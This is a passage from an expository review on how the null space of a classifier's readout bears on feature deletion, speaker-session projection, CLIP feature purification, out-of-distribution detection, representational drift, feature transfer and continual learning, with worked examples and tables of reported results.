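Deletion can help only if something else uses the features, such as a distance between images, a clustering, a retrieval score or a new readout. Suppose each of the 2,048 features has independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the average features of two classes lie 10 apart, entirely within the 1,000 visible directions. The squared distance between two images then averages 4,096 for images of the same class and 4,196 for images of different classes. This gap of 100 is smaller than the distances' standard deviation of about 130. After deletion, the averages are 2,000 and 2,100 and the standard deviation is about 90, so distances separate the classes better.

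If the two averages differed only within the null space, deleting the null-space component would remove the whole difference. That can easily happen when the new use depends on information that was irrelevant to the original task.

Even pure noise in the null component can be worth keeping. Suppose the features are (*s* + *n*, *n*), where *s* is the signal and *n* is noise, and the original readout uses only the first feature. The null component then contains only noise, but a new readout with weights (1, −1) can use it to cancel the noise and recover *s* exactly. This is impossible once the null component is deleted. With unlimited training data, deleting features never improves the best linear readout, but deletion can help when data are scarce because it leaves the new readout fewer directions in which to overfit.

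### Different telephones, same speaker

Speaker recognition provided an early use of projection against unwanted variation. A typical system of the 2000s turned each recording into a long vector and compared vectors to decide whether two recordings had the same speaker. But the vector also depended on the telephone or microphone. In 2005, Solomonoff and colleagues proposed nuisance attribute projection to remove this dependence. A common version works as follows:

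1. Collect several recordings of each of many speakers, made in different sessions.
2. Subtract each speaker's average vector from that speaker's recordings. What remains is variation that the speaker's identity can't explain.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of this variation, and put its leading eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix *U*.
4. Replace every vector *x* with *x − UUᵀx*, which lies in the null space of *Uᵀ*.
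5. Train the speaker classifier on the projected vectors, or compare them directly.

As in attribute erasure, the projection keeps a null space instead of deleting one. The method requires information about which recordings share a speaker, but not about which telephone made them.

For example, suppose one coordinate is +1 or −1 depending on the speaker and another is +3 or −3 depending on the telephone. Recordings of one speaker on two telephones are 6 apart, while recordings of two speakers on one telephone are 2 apart. A nearest-neighbour search would therefore match recordings by telephone. After the projection removes the second coordinate, the search matches them by speaker. The projection would also remove useful information if the speakers' voices differed along the deleted direction.

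McLaren, Vogt and colleagues (2007), in *A comparison of session variability compensation techniques for SVM-based speaker recognition*, built the projection into the similarity function of a support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the margin between classes. The projection reduced the effects of differences between sessions on two standard collections, from the 2005 and 2006 evaluations by the US standards institute NIST. A rival method, which models the session differences while fitting the speaker model, also reduced these effects.

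The within-speaker covariance can also be used to rescale directions instead of deleting them. Kajarekar and Stolcke (2007), in *NAP and WCCN*, compared this rescaling with nuisance attribute projection and found the rescaling more sensitive to the choice of background speakers. Later, Campbell and Karam, in *Simple and Efficient Speaker Comparison using Approximate KL Divergence*, used a weighted form of the projection to compensate for differences between recording channels.

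### Sorting images by colour

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning*, apply a similar projection to CLIP, the model that gives images and their captions similar vectors. They want to sort images by a criterion that a user chooses, such as colour, although shape dominates CLIP's image vectors. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists words for the criterion, and CLIP's text encoder turns them into vectors.
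2. A singular value decomposition of these vectors gives perpendicular directions. The method keeps the strongest and drops the rest, which tend to carry other meanings. It does the same for the other criteria, such as shape and texture.
3. It chooses one or more of the other criteria as noise and projects the image vectors onto the null space of their directions.
4. It projects the result onto the directions for colour.

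Step 4 alone is not enough because the directions for colour and shape in CLIP are not perpendicular. Suppose colour lies along (1, 0) and shape along (0.6, 0.8), and an image has colour *c* and shape *s*. Its vector is (*c* + 0.6*s*, 0.8*s*), so projecting it onto the colour direction gives *c* + 0.6*s*, which mixes the two. Deleting the shape direction first and then projecting gives 0.64*c*, which removes the shape but also loses 36 per cent of the colour signal.

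Wang and colleagues manage this trade-off by scoring each candidate noise subspace. The score is the share of the images' energy that the subspace would remove, multiplied by the share of the target subspace that it would leave intact. In the example, the second share is 0.64. The search adds criteria to the noise subspace as long as the score improves, and it needs no labelled images.

The method was tested on 10,531 synthetic images that can be grouped by texture, shape, colour or count. A standard algorithm clustered the vectors, and normalised mutual information measured how well the clusters matched the true groups, from 0 for no match to 100 for a perfect one. For colour, CLIP's original vectors scored 0.8, and projecting them onto the unrefined colour directions raised the score to 73.9. Adding only the null-space step, which removes noise, gave 79.0. Adding only the selection of strong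 directions gave 87.9, and adding both gave 90.0. Selecting strong directions therefore contributed much more than removing noise. The strongest earlier method, which also uses word lists, scored 88.1.

The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed different criteria, with the refined directions in place.

| Sorting by | Nothing removed | Texture removed | Shape removed | Colour removed | Count removed |
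|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 13.8 | – | 10.5 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| Shape | 82.6 | 82.6 | – | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Colour | 87.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – | 87.9 |
| Count | 25.7 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 26.6 | – |

Removing shape improved the results for colour and count but worsened them for texture, presumably because CLIP's directions for shape and texture share information that distinguishes textures. The scoring rule picked the best option for texture, shape and colour. For count, it picked removing all three other criteria, and this scored 28.5, slightly below removing shape alone.

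When new classifiers were trained on the vectors, the benefit depended on the amount of training data. With one labelled image per colour, a classifier was 82.4 per cent accurate on the purified vectors and 65.7 per cent accurate on those of the earlier method. With ten images per colour, the accuracies were 93.4 and 93.2 per cent. The gains were also small in a harder test on retrieving fashion photographs, where average precision rose from 7.9 to 8.2 per cent without further training, compared with 6.1 per cent for CLIP's original vectors.

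### A blind spot in the logits

The null component can also help a system detect inputs unlike its training data. A dog-breed classifier will assign a breed to a photograph of a bridge, sometimes with high confidence, so many systems add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest detectors use the logits. One popular score, the free energy, is minus the logarithm of the sum of *e* raised to each logit, and tends to be lower for familiar inputs.

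Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) point out in *FEVER-OOD* that no such score can detect an unfamiliar image if its features differ from a familiar image's only in the null component. Differences along directions with small singular values are nearly as hard to detect.

One proposal is to insert a narrower linear layer before the readout, which shrinks the readout's null space, and to penalise small singular values during training. Researchers usually judge detectors of unfamiliar inputs by setting the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass, then measuring how many unfamiliar ones also pass. On 100 ImageNet classes, the changes lowered this false acceptance rate from about 40 to about 36 per cent. However, the inserted layer has a null space of its own, and two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single matrix. The logits therefore still ignore at least as many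 directions of the original features as the number of features minus the number of classes, so the improvement must come from how the changes affect training.

Another approach is to measure the null component directly. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* describes an early attempt, in which a training penalty controls the share of each input's length that lies outside the weights' null space. A detector then flags test inputs for which that share is low. The tests used a small network on top of features from a larger one, with some CIFAR-10 classes left out of training to serve as unfamiliar inputs. The detector outperformed several standard ones but did worse than three others, including one based on the distance to the nearest training examples.

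### Detection with both parts of the features

Zöngür, Hesse and Roth obtained much stronger results in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) by also using the visible directions. They apply a singular value decomposition to the readout and call the directions with large singular values decisive and the others insignificant. The insignificant directions include the null space and directions with small effects. They set the boundary so that the decisive and insignificant parts of the training images' features have about the same average length.

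For the insignificant part, the detector measures the angles between a new image's vector and those of the most similar images in a tenth of the training set. For the decisive part, it rescales the activations with SCALE, an existing method, then computes the free energy from the resulting logits. The final score is the product of the two results, with one raised to a power that the researchers tune on validation data.

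The table gives false acceptance rates in per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images show plants and animals, scenes (two sets), and textures.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN scenes | Places scenes | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the ordinary logits | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| SCALE on all features | 9.5 | 23.3 | 34.5 | 12.9 | 20.1 |
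| Insignificant part only | 42.8 | 56.7 | 69.2 | 8.5 | 44.3 |
| Decisive part only | 6.7 | 15.2 | 22.0 | 43.5 | 21.8 |
| Both parts | 7.2 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 11.0 | 15.1 |

The insignificant part did far better than the other part on textures but worse on everything else. Zöngür and colleagues tested whether this pattern reflects how far the images are from the training data. They compared images using only their angles and measured how often a familiar image scored higher than an unfamiliar one, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance.

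| Part of the features | Images close to the training data | Images far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| All | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Insignificant | 67.5% | 92.7% |

The null component therefore helps detect a change in the kind of image, but it is poor at detecting unknown classes in familiar-looking photographs. Telling unknown classes from known ones seems to need the same features that distinguish the known classes from each other.

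Directions that the readout ignores also worked much better than directions of low variance. For distant images, the exact null space scored 92.2 per cent, compared with 71.6 for the directions left over after principal component analysis. Most of this gap comes from a single direction, which raises every logit equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. In ResNet-50 it aligns closely with the direction of greatest variance, so principal component analysis retains it. Moving it to the leftover directions raised their score to 90.6 per cent.

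Zöngür and colleagues suggest that insignificant directions are informative because training doesn't affect them, so the network behaves there like one with random weights, which still reflects the general statistics of an image. This is partly right, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is a combination of the rows of *W* and so has no null component. But earlier layers compute the visible and null components from shared inputs, and *W* changes during training, so the null component doesn't stay as it was at the start.

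Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, found another reason unfamiliar inputs might stand out. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average features of images from other datasets. During training, these averages became nearly perpendicular to the average features of every known class. In a classifier close to neural collapse, the readout's rows point along the class averages (measured from the overall average), so a vector perpendicular to all of them has little effect on the logits. An individual image may still resemble a known class, since this result concerns averages.

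The size of the benefit depends on the network. In MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, the insignificant part alone had an average false acceptance rate of 68.9 per cent, worse than the 62.4 per cent for the ordinary free energy. Adding the insignificant part to the decisive part still lowered the rate to 21.7 per cent, from 23.7 per cent for the decisive part alone. The method needs training images and a linear readout, and Zöngür and colleagues tested it only on image classification.

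### When a new domain falls into the null space

A large null component can accompany a loss of accuracy. In *Don't forget the nullspace!*, Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers applied to known classes in a new domain, such as digits at a new angle. In networks trained on five image datasets, they found cases where the new data lay in the null space of the features learned from the original domain, and identified this as a cause of classification errors.

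The same shift in the features can make an input easier to detect as unfamiliar and harder to classify. Suppose a classifier subtracts the second feature from the first and outputs "dog" if the resulting score is positive. A photograph of a dog has the features (2, 0, 0) and a sketch of a dog has (0.2, 0, 2), and the score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier labels the photograph correctly almost every time but the sketch only about 66 per cent of the time. It ignores the third feature, but a detector that uses that feature can easily flag the sketch as unfamiliar without identifying it as a dog.

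Accuracy falls because the visible component is weak, and the null component is only a sign of this. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions often approach a constant, roughly the best guess one could make without seeing the input. This is consistent with a shrinking visible component, which leaves a linear readout with only its bias.

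Idnani and colleagues improved accuracy on new domains by projecting intermediate features onto the directions that gave the highest training accuracy. This is consistent with the rule that deleting the readout's null component changes nothing, because their null space is that of the learned features rather than the readout. Later layers may respond to directions that the training data never used, so activity in those directions can disturb the output, as in the earlier example of a feature that was always 0 but had a weight of 5.

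Detection fails if the network has stopped responding to what makes the new domain different. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that this often happens when all the training images come from one domain, such as satellite pictures or microscope slides. Whatever distinguishes that domain from others is the same in every training image, so it doesn't help predict the label, and training does little to make the network represent it. In six of the eight datasets they studied, the features varied along roughly as many directions as there were classes. Unfamiliar images usually still had more activity outside these directions than familiar ones did, but often too little for standard detectors to pick up.

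One remedy starts with DINOv2, a large model trained on varied images, and removes from its features the directions that separate the classes. A small classifier then learns to predict what remains, alongside its normal task. Across the eight collections, this lowered the false acceptance rate for images from other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points for three detectors based on distances in feature space.

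DINOv2's own features had a false acceptance rate of 1.1 per cent for images from other domains, but 81.2 per cent for unknown classes within the same domain. As in the comparison by Zöngür and colleagues, features that aren't organised around the classes work well for detecting images from other domains but badly for detecting unknown classes.

### Ignored stimuli and drifting features

Irrelevant stimuli can affect a network that keeps learning, even after it has learned to ignore them. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, shows that irrelevant stimuli gradually change the features of relevant ones while performance stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift and have observed it in recordings from animals' brains.

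The simplest case is a one-layer network with output *y = Wx*, trained by Oja's rule, which finds the input directions with the most variance. With a learning rate *η*, each input changes the weights by

Δ*W* = *ηy*(*x − Wᵀy*)ᵀ

Split the input into a relevant part *x*ᵣ, which lies in the directions the trained network keeps, and an irrelevant part *x*ᵢ, which it ignores. The output is then *Wx*ᵣ. Since *Wᵀy* reconstructs *x*ᵣ exactly, the difference *x − Wᵀy* is *x*ᵢ, and the change becomes

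Δ*W* = *η*(*Wx*ᵣ)*x*ᵢᵀ

The weights tilt slightly towards the irrelevant stimulus only when an input has both a task-relevant and a task-irrelevant part. Later inputs correct the tilt on average, but they don't return the weights to exactly where they were. Any rotation of the output directions solves the task equally well, so nothing stops them from slowly rotating at random.

Suppose there are *n* input directions, of which the network keeps *m*. If every relevant direction has a variance of 1 and every irrelevant one a much smaller variance *λ*, the drift rate is approximately

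*η*³*λ*²(*m* − 1)(*n* − *m*)/8

Doubling the irrelevant variance therefore quadruples the rate of drift. If the network keeps every direction, *n* − *m* is zero and this kind of drift stops. Pashakhanloo confirmed the pattern on MNIST digits reduced to 20 dimensions. As the network kept more directions, drift first sped up, because there were more ways to rotate, then slowed and stopped at 20.

Similar results hold for a different biologically inspired learning rule and for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input. In a supervised two-layer network with weight decay, features drift even without irrelevant stimuli, but irrelevant stimuli add to the drift. With 50 input directions, 10 of them relevant, and an irrelevant variance of 0.1, Pashakhanloo's formula gives about a sixth more drift. The derivations cover only linear networks with small learning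 rates, although a simulated nonlinear network that tracks a position on a ring also drifted faster with more irrelevant noise. Pashakhanloo found no animal experiments that test the effect directly.

Random noise added directly to the weights also causes drift, but that drift keeps growing with the number of directions the network retains, which could help experimenters tell the two causes apart.

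A rotation preserves the distances between feature vectors, so clustering the current features still works after drift. A probe, an eraser or a nuisance projection fitted to the old features does not rotate with them, so it would need refitting.

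## Reusing features for new tasks

To reuse a trained network, people often discard its readout, freeze the other layers and fit a new readout to the features. The new task may depend on information that the old one didn't need. For example, colour information is surplus in a network that names shapes, but a new readout needs it to sort objects by colour.

### What a family of tasks requires

Meng and colleagues put two inputs *x* and *x′* in the same group if they have the same correct answer, *h(x) = h(x′)*, on every task *h* in a family. With four inputs and two tasks, the groups are easy to list.

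| Input | Is it a square? | Is it a red square? | Group for the first task | Group for both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | yes | yes | A | A1 |
| Blue square | yes | no | A | A2 |
| Red circle | no | no | B | B |
| Blue circle | no | no | B | B |

The first task needs two groups, and the two tasks together need three. The colour of a circle is still irrelevant because neither task depends on it.

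No description coarser than these groups can give exact answers to every task in the family. Any readout gives the same answer for two inputs with the same features. If the features allow an exact answer to every task, those two inputs must agree on every task and so belong to the same group, which means the features determine the group. Adding tasks can't merge groups, since inputs that agree on every task in the larger family also agree on every task in the smaller one.

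The same reasoning shows why a readout can't recover a lost distinction. If red and blue squares have identical features, every readout must answer the second question the same way for both, and one of the answers is wrong. More labels and a more flexible readout make no difference. The size of the loss depends on how often the conflict arises. The lowest possible error rate is

average over *z* of (1 − the probability of the most likely answer given *z*)

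If the four inputs are equally common and the features record only the shape, this is 25 per cent. If 98 per cent of squares are blue, it is 1 per cent, and if the second task involves only circles, it is zero.

A change in scoring can require finer features even when the question stays the same. Suppose the chance of rain is 60 per cent on half of all days and 90 per cent on the other half. "Rain" is the best guess on every day, so features that merge the two kinds of day lose no accuracy. But the best probability forecast from those features is 75 per cent every day, which raises the average cross-entropy loss by about 0.09 bits. In general, the increase is *I(Y;X|Z)*, the information about the answer *Y* that the input *X* contains and the features *Z* lack.

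A minimal representation is a poor choice when later tasks are unknown, because it merges all inputs that the first task doesn't need to distinguish. The theorem that transformers almost surely give different prompts different states suggests that exact merging may be rare in practice. It matters more whether a simple readout can use the differences between those states.

Features that retain more information can be worse for a particular task and readout. Meng and colleagues give an example with two independent random bits, where the task is to tell whether they differ. If the features hold both bits, no linear readout of them is right more than 75 per cent of the time. A linear readout of a single feature that records whether the bits differ is always right, even though the bits cannot be recovered from that feature.

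### Equal on the old task, unequal on new ones

Meng and colleagues tested whether performance on the original task predicts how well a network's features can be reused. Some of their networks learned only that task, usually judging how two inputs were related. Others were also trained so that an extra readout could recover a chosen description of each input. After training, the researchers discarded the extra readout, froze all the networks, and fitted new readouts.

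On Shapes3D, the images of simple solids in a room, all 15 networks were 100 per cent accurate on the original task. The researchers averaged accuracy on 1,004 new rules over several small training sets, with 1 to 16 labelled examples per group. Networks trained only on the original task scored 64.1 per cent, and networks with the extra objective scored about 60 per cent. On CIFAR-100, nine pairs of networks differed by an average of 0.4 points on the original task, but the extra objective raised accuracy on new tasks by 17.2 points. Preserving a description helps tasks that depend on it but can hurt others.

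The benefit of the extra objective also depends on the number of labels. On new tasks built from the preserved description, it improved accuracy by 17.2 points with few labels (95 per cent confidence interval 9.9 to 25.9). With all the labels, the gain was 2.4 points, and the interval included zero (−2.6 to 9.9). The gap on Shapes3D also shrank to less than half a point. Apparently, a readout trained on many labels can use information in almost any linear form, whereas one trained on few labels can use it only if it is prominent. The purified CLIP vectors of the previous section followed the same pattern.

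A further experiment varied the level of detail in the extra objective's labels. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes, each with five finer ones. At the lowest of five levels, the extra labels did not distinguish the finer classes, and at the highest they distinguished all five. Average accuracy on new tasks rose with each level, from 26.7 to 32.1 per cent in a ResNet-18 and from 28.1 to 32.6 per cent in a DenseNet-121. These gains are modest, given that the most detailed labels specify the finer class completely.

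Readouts can also fail because the features have no common format. Meng and colleagues applied reversible changes to the features of one set of frozen networks, then fitted new readouts.

| Reversible change | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| One change, applied to every input | 41.0% |
| Two different changes | 34.5% |
| Four different changes | 26.8% |
| Eight different changes | 18.4% |
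| Changes that vary from input to input | 1.5% |

Undoing the changes restored 41.0 per cent in every case. The paper concludes that the information was recoverable all along, but only someone who knows which change applies to which input can recover it. Suppose a feature is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and a coin toss for each image decides whether to flip its sign. The flipped feature is then independent of colour, and is informative only when combined with a record of the coin tosses. A milder version of this problem could arise in a database that mixes features from two separately trained copies of a network, or from one network before and after its features drifted.

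### Sharper classes, weaker transfer

A training objective can improve performance on the original task while making the features less useful for other tasks. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2021), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained convolutional networks on ImageNet with many losses. Many of these losses gave significantly higher ImageNet accuracy than the standard softmax cross-entropy, but the frozen features transferred substantially worse to other tasks. Features that separated the ImageNet classes less sharply tended to transfer better. This makes sense if sharper separation comes from shrinking the differences within each class, as in neural collapse, because a later task may need those differences.

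The choice of loss had little effect when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers on the new task. A weak result with frozen features therefore doesn't show that a network is a bad starting point for further training.

Later research has complicated the relation between class separation and transfer. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites 2022 work showing that neural collapse extends to new examples and even new classes, which helps explain why pretrained features transfer. It also cites a 2023 finding that limiting collapse within classes during pretraining improves transfer.

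Both can be true if the direction of the collapse matters. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies networks trained without labels and requires little variation only along the directions that separate the new classes. For example, suppose the averages of two new classes differ only along the first feature, by 2, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.2 along that feature and 5 along every other. Although the classes look like one diffuse cloud, assigning each image to the nearer true average very rarely gives an error, because only the first feature affects the assignment and the boundary lies five standard deviations from each average. Estimating those averages from a handful of images would be harder, because scatter in the other directions shifts the estimates.

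The loss of useful variation may also be confined to the last layers. According to Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, earlier studies found that intermediate layers often beat the final one on new tasks, by up to 10 per cent, partly because the last layers specialise in the pretraining objective. Their own method chooses several layers for each new task:

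1. Fit a ridge regression from each layer's features to the new labels, and choose the layer with the best combination of low error and evenly spread variance.
2. Remove from every other layer whatever a linear function of the chosen layers can predict.
3. Choose the layer whose remainder best explains the errors so far, with a penalty for resembling the layers already chosen.
4. Repeat until the set reaches a fixed size.

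The second step resembles a null-space projection, but it removes information that other layers already provide rather than information that a readout doesn't use. The selected layers outperformed standard alternatives across many architectures and kinds of data, and the advantage was larger in deeper networks. Information missing from the features just before the readout may therefore still be available a few layers earlier.

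### Why the surplus may be missing

Some networks do keep information that a later task needs. *Sparse Methods for Vector Embeddings of TPC Data* (2025) trained a ResNet to separate two classes of events in data from time projection chambers, detectors that record the tracks of charged particles. A linear probe on the network's features could then separate three other classes (protons of two energies and alpha particles), a harder problem than the original.

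Part of this success doesn't come from training. The probe also worked on features from a ResNet with random weights, though less well. The follow-up, *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), found that random networks already did substantially better than a naive classifier on new tasks. Training helped a ResNet considerably but helped a PointNet (a network for sets of points) less. The PointNet's random features were already very effective on one of the tasks.

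Features that take several steps to compute have to be learned, but learning them may not improve a network's performance on its training task. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue that networks stop learning new features once they have encoded others that explain the label about equally well. They call this an information saturation bottleneck. The earlier finding that networks can learn colour at the expense of shape when the two always occur together is a small example.

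Their counterexample has two features, with positive examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and negative examples at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two groups, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest point. If that point is (−1, 0), the rule "first feature above 0.5" classifies the other three correctly, and a network biased towards using few features will learn only the first.

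Suppose a later task uses only the two positive points and the negative point (0, 1) from the same data. The second feature would solve this task perfectly. A linear readout of the first feature must misclassify one of the three points, so if half of the examples are negative and the positive ones are evenly split, its accuracy is at most 75 per cent. The network failed to learn the second feature even though its training data warranted it.

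In this example, the first feature is 0 for every negative point and 1 or −1 for every positive one, so a nonlinear readout of it could classify every point correctly. But the network lacks a feature that a linear readout can use. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out nonlinear boundaries because they want to study networks that still make some errors on their training data.

They cite earlier experiments as support. In one, each image combined a simple digit with a harder picture, and the digit matched the picture's label 99 per cent of the time. Researchers trained networks on these images, then refitted the readout on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. With clothing as the harder picture, accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for a network trained directly on that data. With CIFAR photographs, it was 81 per cent, compared with 90 per cent. The networks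 had learned much, but not all, of what they needed from the harder pictures.

An experiment suggests that networks trained on the same data learn different subsets of the useful features. Yang and colleagues trained several ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random seeds, joined their features into one vector and fitted linear readouts for other datasets. They kept the total number of training steps about the same.

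| Networks joined | Steps for each | ImageNet | iNaturalist (species) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

Adding the extra features hardly changes accuracy on ImageNet, as one would expect if each network's features are enough for the original task, but it helps a lot on the new tasks.

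Some of the gain may come from the readout having more features, since five networks supply five times as many as one. An earlier experiment by Zhang and Bottou partly controls for this. A single wider network with as many parameters as four joined ResNet-50s scored 37.3 per cent on iNaturalist, slightly below an ordinary ResNet-50 and well below the joined networks' 46.6 per cent. However, the wider network's readout had only half as many features as the joined networks' readout.

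Yang and colleagues also point to a genomics benchmark, where small models trained directly on each task averaged 0.761, compared with 0.725 for the best pretrained model. Saturation could explain this, but so could differences in architecture or training data. The image experiments are better evidence that learned features may lack surplus information that a later task needs, even when the original training data contained it.

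### Testing the null component on a new task

None of these experiments shows where in the features the information for a new task lies. A direct test would split the features with the old readout and fit new probes to each part:

1. Take the weight matrix of the old readout, subtract the average row from every row, and compute the two projectors.
2. Choose a new task, preferably one whose labels vary among inputs of the same old class, so that a probe can't succeed just by recognising the class.
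3. Fit one probe to the full features, one to the visible component and one to the null component.
4. Give all three the same number of dimensions. With 512 features and ten classes, the null component has about 50 times as many dimensions as the visible one, so it could win on size alone. Random projections to a common size, repeated several times, would remove this advantage.
5. Repeat everything with an untrained network and with random subspaces of the same sizes.

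The results on new images would then distinguish several cases.

| Probe on the visible component | Probe on the null component | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | inaccurate | the new task uses directions that the old readout also uses |
| inaccurate | accurate | most of the accessible information lies in directions that the old readout ignores |
| accurate | accurate | both components carry the information |
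| inaccurate | inaccurate, though the full probe is accurate | the new readout has to combine the two components |

Readers can easily infer too much from the second row. Suppose there are two features, shape and colour, each +1 or −1, and the old readout computes the shape plus 0.2 times the colour. Its null direction is (−0.2, 1), so the null component is proportional to the colour minus 0.2 times the shape. This value is ±0.8 or ±1.2 and has the same sign as the colour, so a linear probe on the null component always identifies the colour. A linear probe on the visible component is right at most 75 per cent of the time. Yet changing the colour changes the old readout's score. An accurate null probe therefore shows that the null component contains information about the property, but testing whether the old readout ignores the property requires varying it.

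No published study appears to have run this full comparison on a new task. The closest is *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026). Chandrasekhar and Melnyk drew 256 random directions instead of training probes, and kept the directions fixed while the network learned. In the strict version of their method, they projected both the directions and the features onto the null space of the finished readout. They then measured how closely the resulting values were related to each example's difficulty, defined as the finished network's error on it.

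With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average of the possible answers. How widely those answers vary affects the expected error but not the best prediction, so the output doesn't have to encode that variation. The rest of the features might still encode it, which is a reason to look for it there.

One task was to estimate which way the surfaces in a photograph face. During training, a nonlinear measure of the relation between the null component and difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.009 to 0.015, while a linear measure stayed at about 0.016. Fixed directions became more informative about difficulty in this task and in filling in missing parts of images, but not in classifying CIFAR-100.

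These values are small, and a random direction can easily miss information that a trained probe would find. Difficulty is also a property of the old task. The experiment shows that the null component can change systematically during training without receiving gradient directly from the loss, but it doesn't establish how useful that component is for a new task.

### Learning tasks one after another

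Freezing the features protects the old task but prevents the network from learning additional features that the new task needs. Continual learning instead keeps training the shared layers on each new task, which can destroy performance on earlier ones.

Similar tasks can make this worse. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, analyses a linear network that learns two tasks in turn with the same weights. Let *a* be the similarity of the tasks' input features and *b* the similarity of the outputs they require, both between 0 and 1. If the inputs vary along few directions compared with their size, the average results are

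transfer = *a*(2*b* − *a*)

retention = 1 − *a*²(*a*² − 2*ab* + 1)

Transfer measures performance on the second task after learning only the first, and retention measures performance on the first task after learning the second. For both, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than before any training.

| Feature similarity *a* | Output similarity *b* | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
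| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The worst case is a new task whose inputs have familiar features but require new answers, because the network responds strongly to them with the old outputs. Many systems avoid this by fitting a separate readout for each task, but the shared layers can still change in ways that spoil the old features. If learning a new task changes an old input's features by Δ*z*, only the visible part of Δ*z*, the component orthogonal to the old readout's null space, affects the old logits.

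Anthes and colleagues used this split to compare five methods of continual learning. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then on ten further tasks from CIFAR-100. They defined stability as final accuracy on the first task and plasticity as accuracy on the last. Two of the methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence, penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Learning without forgetting trains the network so that its old readouts respond to the new images as they did before. Data replay mixes in stored examples from old tasks, and gradient episodic memory uses such examples to block updates that would increase the loss on old tasks.

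All five methods could make the network stable, but EWC and synaptic intelligence clearly reduced its plasticity. Learning without forgetting reduced plasticity somewhat when stability was very high, and the two methods with stored examples did not reduce it. As the first three methods made the network more stable, they reduced change in both the visible and the null component, although reducing change in the null component does not help with the first task. The methods with stored examples allowed considerable change in both components, presumably because the examples reveal which visible changes are harmless. The same patterns appeared in a larger network trained on a subset of ImageNet.

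This comparison shows only a correlation between movement in the null space and plasticity. To test the cause, Anthes and colleagues trained a linear network with 11 hidden units on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9. During the second task, they multiplied each update to the hidden layer's weights by

*αP₁ + βP₀*

where *P₁* and *P₀* are the projectors onto the visible and null directions of the first readout. If *α* is 0, the update can't change the first task's outputs. With *α* = 0 and *β* = 1, the network was about as stable as one with a frozen hidden layer, and it learned the second task as well as an unrestricted network. Lowering *β* made it learn the second task less well and did nothing for stability. In a deep network, confining updates to the estimated null space cost a little plasticity, but the result was still better than EWC on both measures.

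This kind of protection preserves only the old task's outputs. Suppose the features are (*a*, *b*) and the old readout uses only *a*. Training on a second task that needs another number *c* may replace *b* with *c*. Both tasks then work, but *b* is no longer available for a third task that needs it. Changes in the null space don't affect the old outputs, which makes the space useful for new learning but also means that this learning can erase the surplus information there.

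Other methods use the null space of the old data. They allow a change Δ*M* to a layer's weights only if Δ*M x* = 0 for every input *x* that the layer received during earlier tasks.

| | Null space of the old readout | Null space of the old data |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts | which feature directions can change | which input directions the update responds to |
| Keeps fixed | the old task's logits | the layer's whole output for old inputs |
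| Requires | the readout's weights | a summary of the old inputs |
| Surplus information about old inputs | can be overwritten | stays as it was in that layer |

The second restriction protects more but leaves less room for learning. If the old inputs vary in every direction, no change satisfies it exactly.

A penalty can serve as a softer version. Hiratani shows that penalising weight changes by their effect on the old outputs, as measured by the Fisher information, gives perfect retention in the linear model, however similar the tasks are. Penalising each weight separately takes much less computation but is less reliable. Suppose every old input is a multiple of (1, 1). Raising the first weight and lowering the second by the same amount then leaves every old output unchanged. But changing either weight alone would alter the outputs, so a penalty calculated separately for each weight discourages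 this harmless change. EWC normally uses such a penalty, which may be one reason it restricts the null component.

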